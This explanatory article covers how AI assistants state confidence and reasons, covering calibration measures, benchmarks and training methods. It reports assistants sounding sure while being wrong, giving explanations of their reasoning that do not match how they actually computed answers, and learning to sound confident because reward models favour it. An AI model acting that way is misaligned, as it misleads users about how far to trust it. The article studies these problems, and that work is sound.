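# Training AI assistants to state the basis and strength of their beliefs

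## What does it mean for an assistant to state the basis and strength of a belief?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. When an assistant makes a false claim, it often sounds as confident as when it makes a true one. Researchers have therefore been working on assistants that also state why they make a claim, how sure they are of it, and what would lead them to withdraw it.

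A gardener writes that the lower leaves of a tomato plant have turned yellow, and asks why. An assistant could reply, "Your plant is short of nitrogen." Or it could reply, "I'm about 70% sure your plant is short of nitrogen. The oldest leaves yellowed first, and a plant short of nitrogen moves it from old leaves into new growth. If you find brown spots with rings in them, I'd suspect a fungus instead."

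Both replies make the same claim, but the longer one adds three statements about it. The 70% is the *stated confidence*, which is how likely an assistant says its claim is to be true, in a number or in words. The remark about old leaves is the *stated basis*, the reasons, evidence or sources an assistant gives for a claim. The ringed spots are the *revision condition*, the evidence that the assistant says would change its view. Any one of these statements can be false while the others are true. For example, the remark about old leaves may be correct while the 70% is far too high, or the assistant may keep its nitrogen diagnosis after the gardener reports the spots.

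Developers train an assistant in stages, and each stage affects what it later says about itself. In pretraining, the network learns to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Pretraining penalises a network for putting too much probability on its top-ranked answers, because this makes its predictions of the text worse. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty explains why models fresh from pretraining are well calibrated on many question-answering tasks when they answer without reasoning at length first, even though nobody trained them to be.

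Preference training then moves the model towards answers that human raters, or a model imitating them, prefer. Together with training on example conversations, it turns a text predictor into an assistant, which tends to be overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this tuning. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 13.1. Many models also go through correctness-only reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers regardless of stated confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average confidence of one small model rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during such training, while its overconfidence got worse.

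### What a model's belief could be

The gardener will naturally take "70%" as a report of how strongly the assistant believes its diagnosis, but philosophers disagree about whether an assistant has degrees of belief to report.

"Belief" might mean a stable disposition to give a particular answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example of asking a model who directed *Fight Club*. If it names David Fincher in 95 of 100 separate tries, one might put its confidence at about 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, 40% seems a better estimate. Confidence might also mean the probability distribution behind these tallies. A model assigns some probability to every possible string of words, and a researcher can add up the probabilities of strings that give the same answer, such as "Paris"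 and "It's Paris". Or confidence might mean an internal state, a pattern of activity in the network that tracks how likely the claim is. Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect truth or falsehood from the network's activity.

The spread of a model's answers can differ from its credence, a philosopher's word for degree of belief. The spread comes from the random draw by which the model generates text, whereas a credence concerns uncertainty about the world. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that inferring one from the other requires an assumption that most work leaves unstated. The spread also depends on settings the user picks, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution the answers are drawn from and so can make the same model look sure or unsure.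 Keeling and Street think the setting used in training is a defensible choice, but they know of no mechanism that would reliably make the spread of answers reflect a credence. A single stated confidence level is even less reliable, because it is one random draw among several the model could have produced. A successful probe shows that the network holds information about what is true, but this doesn't establish that it holds degrees of belief.

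They conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual measurements might miss credences even if they exist. Other philosophers are more willing to attribute beliefs to AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main theories of belief, from those that require only the right dispositions to those that require internal representations, and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs.

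Even a model with beliefs might be unable to assert them. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that assertion requires cooperation, and that a cooperative speaker respects the listener by taking the listener's purposes into account and acting accordingly. He argues that we owe respect in return to anyone who respects us in this way. Since we owe present-day models no such respect, he concludes that they don't respect us and therefore cannot assert. Defenders of machine assertion reply that an airport announcement informs travellers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it, because what matters to travellers is that the source is reliable. Almotahari's argument doesn't refute that point, and he allows that models may pass on knowledge much as a reliable clock does. This is nearly enough for someone who wants information, since they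 can learn from a model that asserts nothing, provided that what it tells them is right.

Empirical researchers mostly set these disputes aside and use a functional definition, under which a model has a belief, for practical purposes, if supposing so lets an observer predict what it will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models have beliefs in this sense. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting social-science experiments. For each case they gave a model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted one number per case to represent the model's degree of belief, and checked whether a number inferred from some of the responses predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions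 put pairs of responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. In the best of them, the answer to a plain request for a probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet.

Matta and colleagues found less coherence. If a question has two steps, such as where the director of *Fight Club* was born, a model should be at least as confident about the second step, once it has Fincher's name, as about the whole question. Their main test used a single open model with 30 billion parameters and measured its confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed. Its confidence broke the rule on 31% of questions. No consistent set of probabilities permits that, so either the model's credences were incoherent or its samples did not reflect them. Smolin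 and Wilder's results improve steadily with capability, so the two teams may disagree partly because they tested different models. Talking about belief seems reasonably safe for the strongest models and imprecise for the rest. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that a model believes anything.

Two of their findings, and one from another paper, complicate the picture of a belief as one fixed number. When they had models reason about the same case several times, the line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the resulting probabilities. An assistant's "own view" can therefore depend on the conversation as much as on the model. Instances of the same model still tended to agree, well beyond chance. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds that a belief's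 strength differs from its stability. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief that Oslo is in Norway easier to change. Dies and colleagues used probes on 12 models to compare claims of matched probability. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable claims shifted more under repeated challenge. Stated confidence, even when accurate, is therefore a poor guide to what would change an assistant's view.

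### Two standards for confidence

Suppose the assistant is asked about the tomato plant a hundred times and blames nitrogen in 70 answers and a fungus in the rest. Then "70%" correctly describes the assistant's own state, but it may not match how often such diagnoses are right. If they are correct only half the time, a gardener who relies on that number will trust the diagnosis too much. An assistant might also blame nitrogen every time and say "70%" because training has taught it that such diagnoses are right about that often. That number would match the diagnoses' accuracy but misreport the assistant's own state, since its answer never varies.

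*Calibration* is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and how often it is right. About 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence should be true. *Faithful calibration* is the match between the confidence a model's words convey and its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed this idea in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, arguing that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should hedge.

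The argument for putting the internal standard first is that a model can meet it without knowing the truth. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and everything needed to report that accurately is inside the system. Training a model's stated confidence to match the world requires correct answers to learn from, and according to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), it may also overwrite the beliefs the model started with. Confident errors pass the internal standard, which Yona, Geva and Matias accept, calling them "honest mistakes". The internal standard therefore suits someone checking whether an assistant is candid, while a gardener about to use fertiliser needs the assistant's confidence to match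 the world.

That standard is hard to apply, partly because a phrase like "I think" could faithfully express a model's confidence even if people use the phrase differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, judged 13 models by their own usage and found that the confidence behind a given phrase still varied from one kind of task to another. The internal state being reported may also be unstable. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain on a seven-point scale. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used a tool whose description promised relief, though the tool did nothing for the task. The experiment doesn't show whether the reports were false or accurately described a state that the tool's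 wording had changed.

### Two senses of "basis"

The basis of a belief can also mean two things. Asked why it blames nitrogen, the assistant can give the evidence for the claim or the causes that produced its answer. Suppose the gardener had mentioned owning a bag of nitrogen fertiliser, and that remark led the assistant to blame nitrogen. The argument from old leaves would still be good plant science, but it would be an untrue account of how the assistant reached its answer.

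*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. The model ran two processes in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one, which justifies the answer but isn't how the model reached it.

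Philosophers have long made this distinction for people, separating the reason for which someone holds a belief from good reasons the person merely has (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Basing Relation*). What causes a belief is also not always the person's reason for holding it. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, a woman's brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head, but the lesion is not her reason for holding them. Causes and reasons are hard to tell apart in a language model, and researchers studying assistants generally look for something simpler, a *faithful reason*, which reflects what produced the answer rather than only sounding plausible. Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) describes a dispositional account, on which a belief is based on a reason if losing the reason would lead the believer to revise or drop the belief. This suggests a test in which an experimenter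 removes the supposed reason and checks whether the answer changes. The account also connects the stated basis to the revision condition, because an assistant that relies on the pattern of yellowing in old leaves should reconsider if it learns that the new leaves yellowed first.

### Scoring stated confidence

Standard scores compare an assistant's stated confidence with whether its answers were right. The table below illustrates this with ten answers, five given at 90% confidence and five at 60%. The squared error is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The last column shows what the error would have been if the assistant had said 60% every time.

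| Answer | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared error | Squared error at a constant 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 90% | no | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 60% | yes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | yes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.36 |
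| Average | 75% | 6 of 10 | 0.225 | 0.24 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose an assistant gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and the other half with 60% confidence. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

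The *Brier score* is the average of the squared errors, here 0.225, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, so it can also serve as a reward in training.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71.

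If the assistant instead says 60% every time, all ten answers fall into one group with 60% accuracy, and the ECE drops from 0.15 to zero, a perfect score. But right and wrong answers now carry the same number, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the user learns nothing about which answers to doubt. The Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.225 to 0.24. Relabelling the two original groups as 80% and 40% would work better, because the ECE would again be zero, the Brier score would fall to 0.20, and the AUROC would stay at 0.71. Changing the labels can easily fix calibration, but it cannot improve discrimination as long as the answers keep the same order of confidence.

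An assistant with weak discrimination withholds many right answers if it stays silent when unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71, the same as in the table. It had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its errors down to 5%.

Matta and colleagues stress that a calibration score also depends on the questions used to compute it. If the first five answers in the table were about geography and the last five about medicine, the constant 60% would be 20 points too low on geography and 20 points too high on medicine. The overall ECE would still be zero because the two errors cancel out, so a patient who trusted it would not see that the assistant was overconfident about medicine.

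## How well does an assistant's stated confidence match what it knows?

To check whether an assistant's stated confidence matches its internal state, researchers need to measure that state independently of what the assistant says about itself. They do this using token probabilities, repeated answers to the same question, and activity inside the network.

### Confidence signals inside a model

On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probability the model gives to an answer such as "B" as the next token. For a free answer, the researcher can multiply the probabilities of its tokens or measure the entropy of the distribution, which is how widely the probability spreads. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of one bit, while 97% and 3% give about 0.19 bits. These measurements take almost no extra computation, but they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the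 wording. A model may split its probability between "short of nitrogen" and "lacking nitrogen", even though both express the same diagnosis. Companies also often withhold the probabilities of their commercial models.

Asking the same question several times avoids both problems. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes an assistant that was asked three times for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The real birthday is in autumn, but the assistant answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, any of which would have looked fine alone.

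For longer answers, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) splits the answer into separate assertions and draws 20 more answers to the same question. A second model scores each new answer 0 if it supports an assertion, 0.5 if it leaves the assertion open and 1 if it contradicts it. The model's internal confidence in the assertion is one minus the average score. If 14 of the new answers support the nitrogen diagnosis, 4 leave it open and 2 contradict it, the confidence is 1 − (4 × 0.5 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.8. The method takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a model has thoroughly learned something false, because the model repeats the error every time.

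A probe is a classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. To build one, a researcher records the activations at some layer while the model answers many questions, trains the classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, and tests it on new questions. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to flag doubtful steps in its reasoning. A probe on the activations around the first flag could predict whether the final answer would be wrong, and it worked best on activations from the middle layers.

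Much of the interest in these signals dates to two 2022 papers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. The models could also estimate the chance that their own answers were true. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers, and its stated confidence stayed fairly well calibrated on kinds of problems it had not seen in training.

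Later work has mostly confirmed that models contain information about whether their answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the entropy of a single answer separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence does. It also notes an older finding that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities after preference training. Both findings can be true, despite the apparent conflict. Preference training can make the probabilities too high or too low, which harms calibration, but still largely preserve their order, which is what discrimination depends on.

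Simply asking a model for this information has not proved reliable. Guo and colleagues examined the network just before it wrote its confidence, using a logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one and so shows which number the network is heading for. Before any calibration training, the network was heading for high numbers whether its answer was right or wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency* summarises work by Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the signals for being right and for stated confidence lie at right angles to each other inside the network. A change in one need not change the other, so a network can contain a signal that an answer is probably wrong and still print "95%".

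A model's internal signals about what it knows can also be wrong. Naru News reports that in the Claude model Anthropic's researchers traced, a circuit for "I don't know" is on by default and a familiar name switches it off. When the name is familiar but the model doesn't have the fact in question, the circuit may switch off anyway, and the model makes something up.

### What models say when asked for a number

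In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues measured the confidence that three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) state without calibration training. They drew ten responses to each question in a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. The stated values clustered at a few high numbers, even for wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's values still clustered this way after training with a reward for calibration.

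Other small models behave similarly. *Distilling Self-Consistency* reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, so a user learns almost nothing from it. Guo and colleagues' starting model answered only 34.5% of its factual questions correctly, and it gave a confidence above 0.7 for 88.6% of its errors.

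Larger commercial models do better, though not all of them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions were mathematics, a quarter were spatial puzzles and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guesses at random and always gives its confidence as 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103.

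One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and the model answered more questions correctly. It got 82.7% right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 83% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored about 0.208 by the same method. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score far more than the model's. This is one person on a small test, but it suggests that even a leading model's confidence was less informative than its score implies.

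Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Longer reasoning also helped, up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high, where lower is better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the confidence a model states when prompted may partly reflect how it follows instructions, as well as how uncertain it is.

### Overconfidence and its exceptions

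Language models are overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all question sets, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The average hides the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists have known in people since the 1970s. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Michael and colleagues think the most likely explanation is statistical. Difficulty changes accuracy a lot and confidence only a little. If an assistant says 90% on an easy test and 85% on a hard one, but is right 97% and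 60% of the time, it is underconfident by 7 points on the first and overconfident by 25 on the second, both because its stated confidence barely changes.

LifeEval tests how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when only the difficulty of the task changes. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from United States life tables. At the narrowest range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. As the range widened, the models moved towards underconfidence.

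The team also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as the real chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with that chance. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, had a slope of 0.996. The six chat models averaged 0.732, and the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.168. The reasoning models' average confidence on LifeEval was 53.5% and their accuracy was 54.2%, so as a group they were not overconfident there.

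Newer models vary just as much. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) reports a small company audit that included a quiz on reading charts. Each model answered 102 items and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Right | Mean stated confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9 | +0.8 |
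| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9 | −6.2 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6 | −1.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7 | −5.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3% | 97.8 | +13.5 |

Four of the six were underconfident, as the hard-easy effect predicts for an easy quiz. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored lower than the others but was nearly as confident as GPT-5.6-sol. The near-perfect figure for GPT-5.6-sol is somewhat suspect, since stating 98% confidence on every answer would have looked just as good on this quiz. In a harder part of the same audit, the models searched a folder of financial documents for answers. GPT-5.6-sol got 82.9% right when the folder held only the relevant documents and 78.9% when they were buried in other material. On the questions that needed the most steps, the six models in that part got between 38% and 71% right with the evidence buried. Sánchez writes that confidence was the same whether an answer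 was right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and an audit of its automatic grader found that some of its conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are marked.

The hard-easy effect does not explain why Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench, including the hard ones. On the unknowable questions, the strongest models gave their confidence as 25%, the correct figure for a blind guess, but picked the right option far more often than that. The volunteer got only 28% of these questions right, so the models apparently had or could infer relevant information that their stated confidence did not reflect. Claude Sonnet 4 was also about 4 points underconfident on LifeEval, and Fable 5 had the largest shortfall on the chart quiz. Something in Anthropic's recent training may lower stated confidence, but none of these tests was designed to check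 that.

### Declining to answer

An assistant can also express low confidence by declining to answer, and most of the published figures for the newest models concern this behavior. The main benchmark is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It consists of factual questions on more than 40 topics, which models answer without access to search. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and a refusal scores zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't answer correctly.

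Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Claude Fable 5 led the rankings by June 2026, but Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this to its knowledge rather than its restraint. It ranked first for accuracy but, according to the article *Behold Mythos!*, only 15th for avoiding wrong answers. The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 5, released later that year, also tended to answer more often when it was uncertain.

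Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the same trade-off. On the benchmark's public questions, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

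Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that drops questions most models had mastered, gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, compared with 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. That share, called the hallucination rate, is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's hallucination rate and net score together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at declining to answer questions it can't answer correctly.

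A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis table listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as the best, with a rate of 1%. A model that size can answer few questions correctly, so it presumably achieved this rate by declining to answer nearly all of them. The rate depends on how often a model guesses as well as on whether it can distinguish guesses from facts it has learned. A perfectly calibrated assistant that answered whenever it was at least 55% sure could still give many wrong answers.

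### Do hedging words track internal confidence?

Most people never ask an assistant for a percentage, and instead judge its confidence from phrases like "it's probably" or "I think", or from the lack of any hedge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed the standard of faithful calibration in 2024, but tested only commercial models on two sets of short factual questions. Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. They had another model rate how decisive each assertion sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared this rating with the tested model's internal confidence, measured by the agreement among repeated samples. A perfect match scores 1, and every level of internal confidence has equal weight in the score.

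Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' faithfulness scores averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. The models often didn't hedge at all, and their wording remained almost fully decisive even when their answers were inconsistent. Many scores were near 0.5 because a model that always sounds certain scores 1 when its internal confidence is 1 and 0 when its internal confidence is 0, and the average of the two is 0.5.

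Asking the models to express doubt where appropriate helped, and the exact wording of the request made little difference. With the best prompt for each dataset, average scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. These scores are unimpressive, because a model that hedged every claim at half strength would score about 0.75 while giving the user no useful information. The correlation across datasets between how decisive a model sounded and how confident it was is more informative, and it was close to zero for most of the models.

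Methods that bring an assistant's stated confidence closer to its accuracy don't necessarily bring it closer to what the assistant knows. Liu and colleagues tried Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting technique in which the model sets out relevant facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score dropped from 0.57 to 0.21 with this technique.

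Liu and Cohan measured how much the meaning of a hedge changes across questions, judging each model by its own usage. For each phrase, they computed the model's average internal confidence in sentences containing it, then tested how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase on other questions. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and 0.26 on a different kind of task. Strong and weak hedges also often reflected nearly the same internal confidence.

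The models' phrases kept a much more consistent order from task to task when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as one of the phrases. With it included, the correlation between the rankings was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39. For these models, most of the information comes from whether there is a hedge at all, and little from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

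### Why training pushes confidence up

The usual explanation for overconfidence starts with the people who rate answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) examined the comparisons that developers use for preference training and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models, which learn to imitate raters, gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. An assistant trained against such a reward can score higher by sounding sure without becoming more accurate.

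The gap that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured before and after tuning fits this account, but it combines the effects of several training stages. Liu and colleagues compared the stages separately using the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, whose developers released the model after each stage. In the underlying Llama model, before any assistant training, the correlation between decisive wording and internal confidence was 0.65. It fell to 0.40 after training on example conversations and to −0.08 after preference training, then rose to 0.14 after a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On this measure, the Llama model hedged more when it was less sure, and preference training removed what remained of that tendency.

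Liu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from their main score, which rose from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55 over the three Tulu stages with the best prompts. They suggest that reinforcement learning may help a model follow an instruction to express doubt. The rise is small, and without such an instruction the score fell from 0.40 to 0.38. Both readings could be right if a tuned model hedges a little better when instructed to, but no better, or worse, without the instruction. The evidence comes from one small model family, and the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters showed a near-zero correlation both before and after tuning.

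Tests create the same incentive as raters. According to a research paper cited by Naru News, 9 of 10 widely used AI tests give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who choose between model versions by test score will therefore tend to keep the one that guesses.

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness raised average stated confidence to near certainty, even though no human rater was involved. A likely reason is that this kind of training makes everything in a successful response more probable, including the confidence stated in it. If high stated confidence accompanies right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones, each round of training reinforces it, and no penalty for confident errors counteracts the effect.

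If this kind of training were the only cause of poor calibration, reasoning models should be the worst calibrated, since they typically get the most of it. The evidence is mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that fine-tuning for reasoning can make models worse at declining unanswerable questions. On LifeEval, however, the reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. LifeEval may suit reasoning models because they can work out the odds at length from what they remember about life expectancy, which they can't do with a half-remembered fact. The two groups also differ in size, age and developer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

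## How can an assistant be trained to state its confidence accurately?

Neither preference training nor correctness-only reinforcement learning rewards accurate confidence, so a developer who wants it has to add something to training that compares the model's stated confidence with how often the model is right. This is difficult because nobody knows the correct confidence for a single question. For example, an answer key gives the director of *Fight Club* but not the probability that a particular model will name him.

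### Fine-tuning on success rates

The most direct solution is to estimate that chance by counting. A developer asks the model the same question 50 times, checks the answers and finds that 35 are right. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on chosen examples) to write "70%" after its answer to that question. After training on enough questions, the model should learn to write suitable numbers for questions that nobody has tested.

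Sampling takes a lot of compute, so some teams have looked for shortcuts. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its average accuracy over a group of similar questions as the target. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *ConfTuner* that this treats every question in a group as equally hard. SaySelf, a later method in their comparison, sets a separate target for each question from the agreement among 100 responses, which means generating nine million responses for 90,000 questions.

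Ordinary fine-tuning also treats the target number as a word to copy, so if the target is "70", it penalizes "69" as much as "5".

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids both problems. The model answers each question once, and a checker marks the answer right or wrong. The method then looks at the probability the model gives to each number from 0 to 100 as its next word. If *w*(*c*) is the probability of writing the number *c*, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

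loss = sum over all *c* of *w*(*c*) × (*c*/100 − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a Brier score averaged over everything the model might have written. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of writing "90" and a 20% chance of writing "50". If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. If the answer is right, the loss is only about 0.06.

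The method doesn't require knowing the true chance that an answer is right. If that chance is *p*, the expected squared error from writing *c* is (*c*/100 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is the same for every *c*, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to *p*. Marking a single answer right or wrong gives only a rough estimate of *p*, but the errors average out over many questions that look alike to the model.

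Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 questions, with one response each, from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Training took 4 minutes, compared with 120 for SaySelf on the same hardware. The ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, it fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.38 to 0.29, and was still badly overconfident on HotpotQA itself. Under a proper scoring rule, a model minimizes its expected loss by stating its actual confidence, but training may not reach that minimum.

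In a further test, Li and colleagues had the trained Llama model rate its confidence in answers written by GPT-4o. Its ECE was 0.10 on average, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. The Llama model has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it must have been judging from the question and the answer alone. Calibration training may therefore partly teach a model which questions language models tend to get wrong. That is useful to a user who wants a reliable number, but it isn't evidence that the model is reporting on its own internal state.

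Checking answers also costs money, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reduces that cost by splitting the training into two stages. In the first stage of the method, called EliCal, the model answers each of about 560,000 questions 20 times and learns to predict how many of those answers agree with its main answer. This stage requires no answer key. In the second stage, the model learns from 1,000 questions with checked answers how agreement relates to being right.

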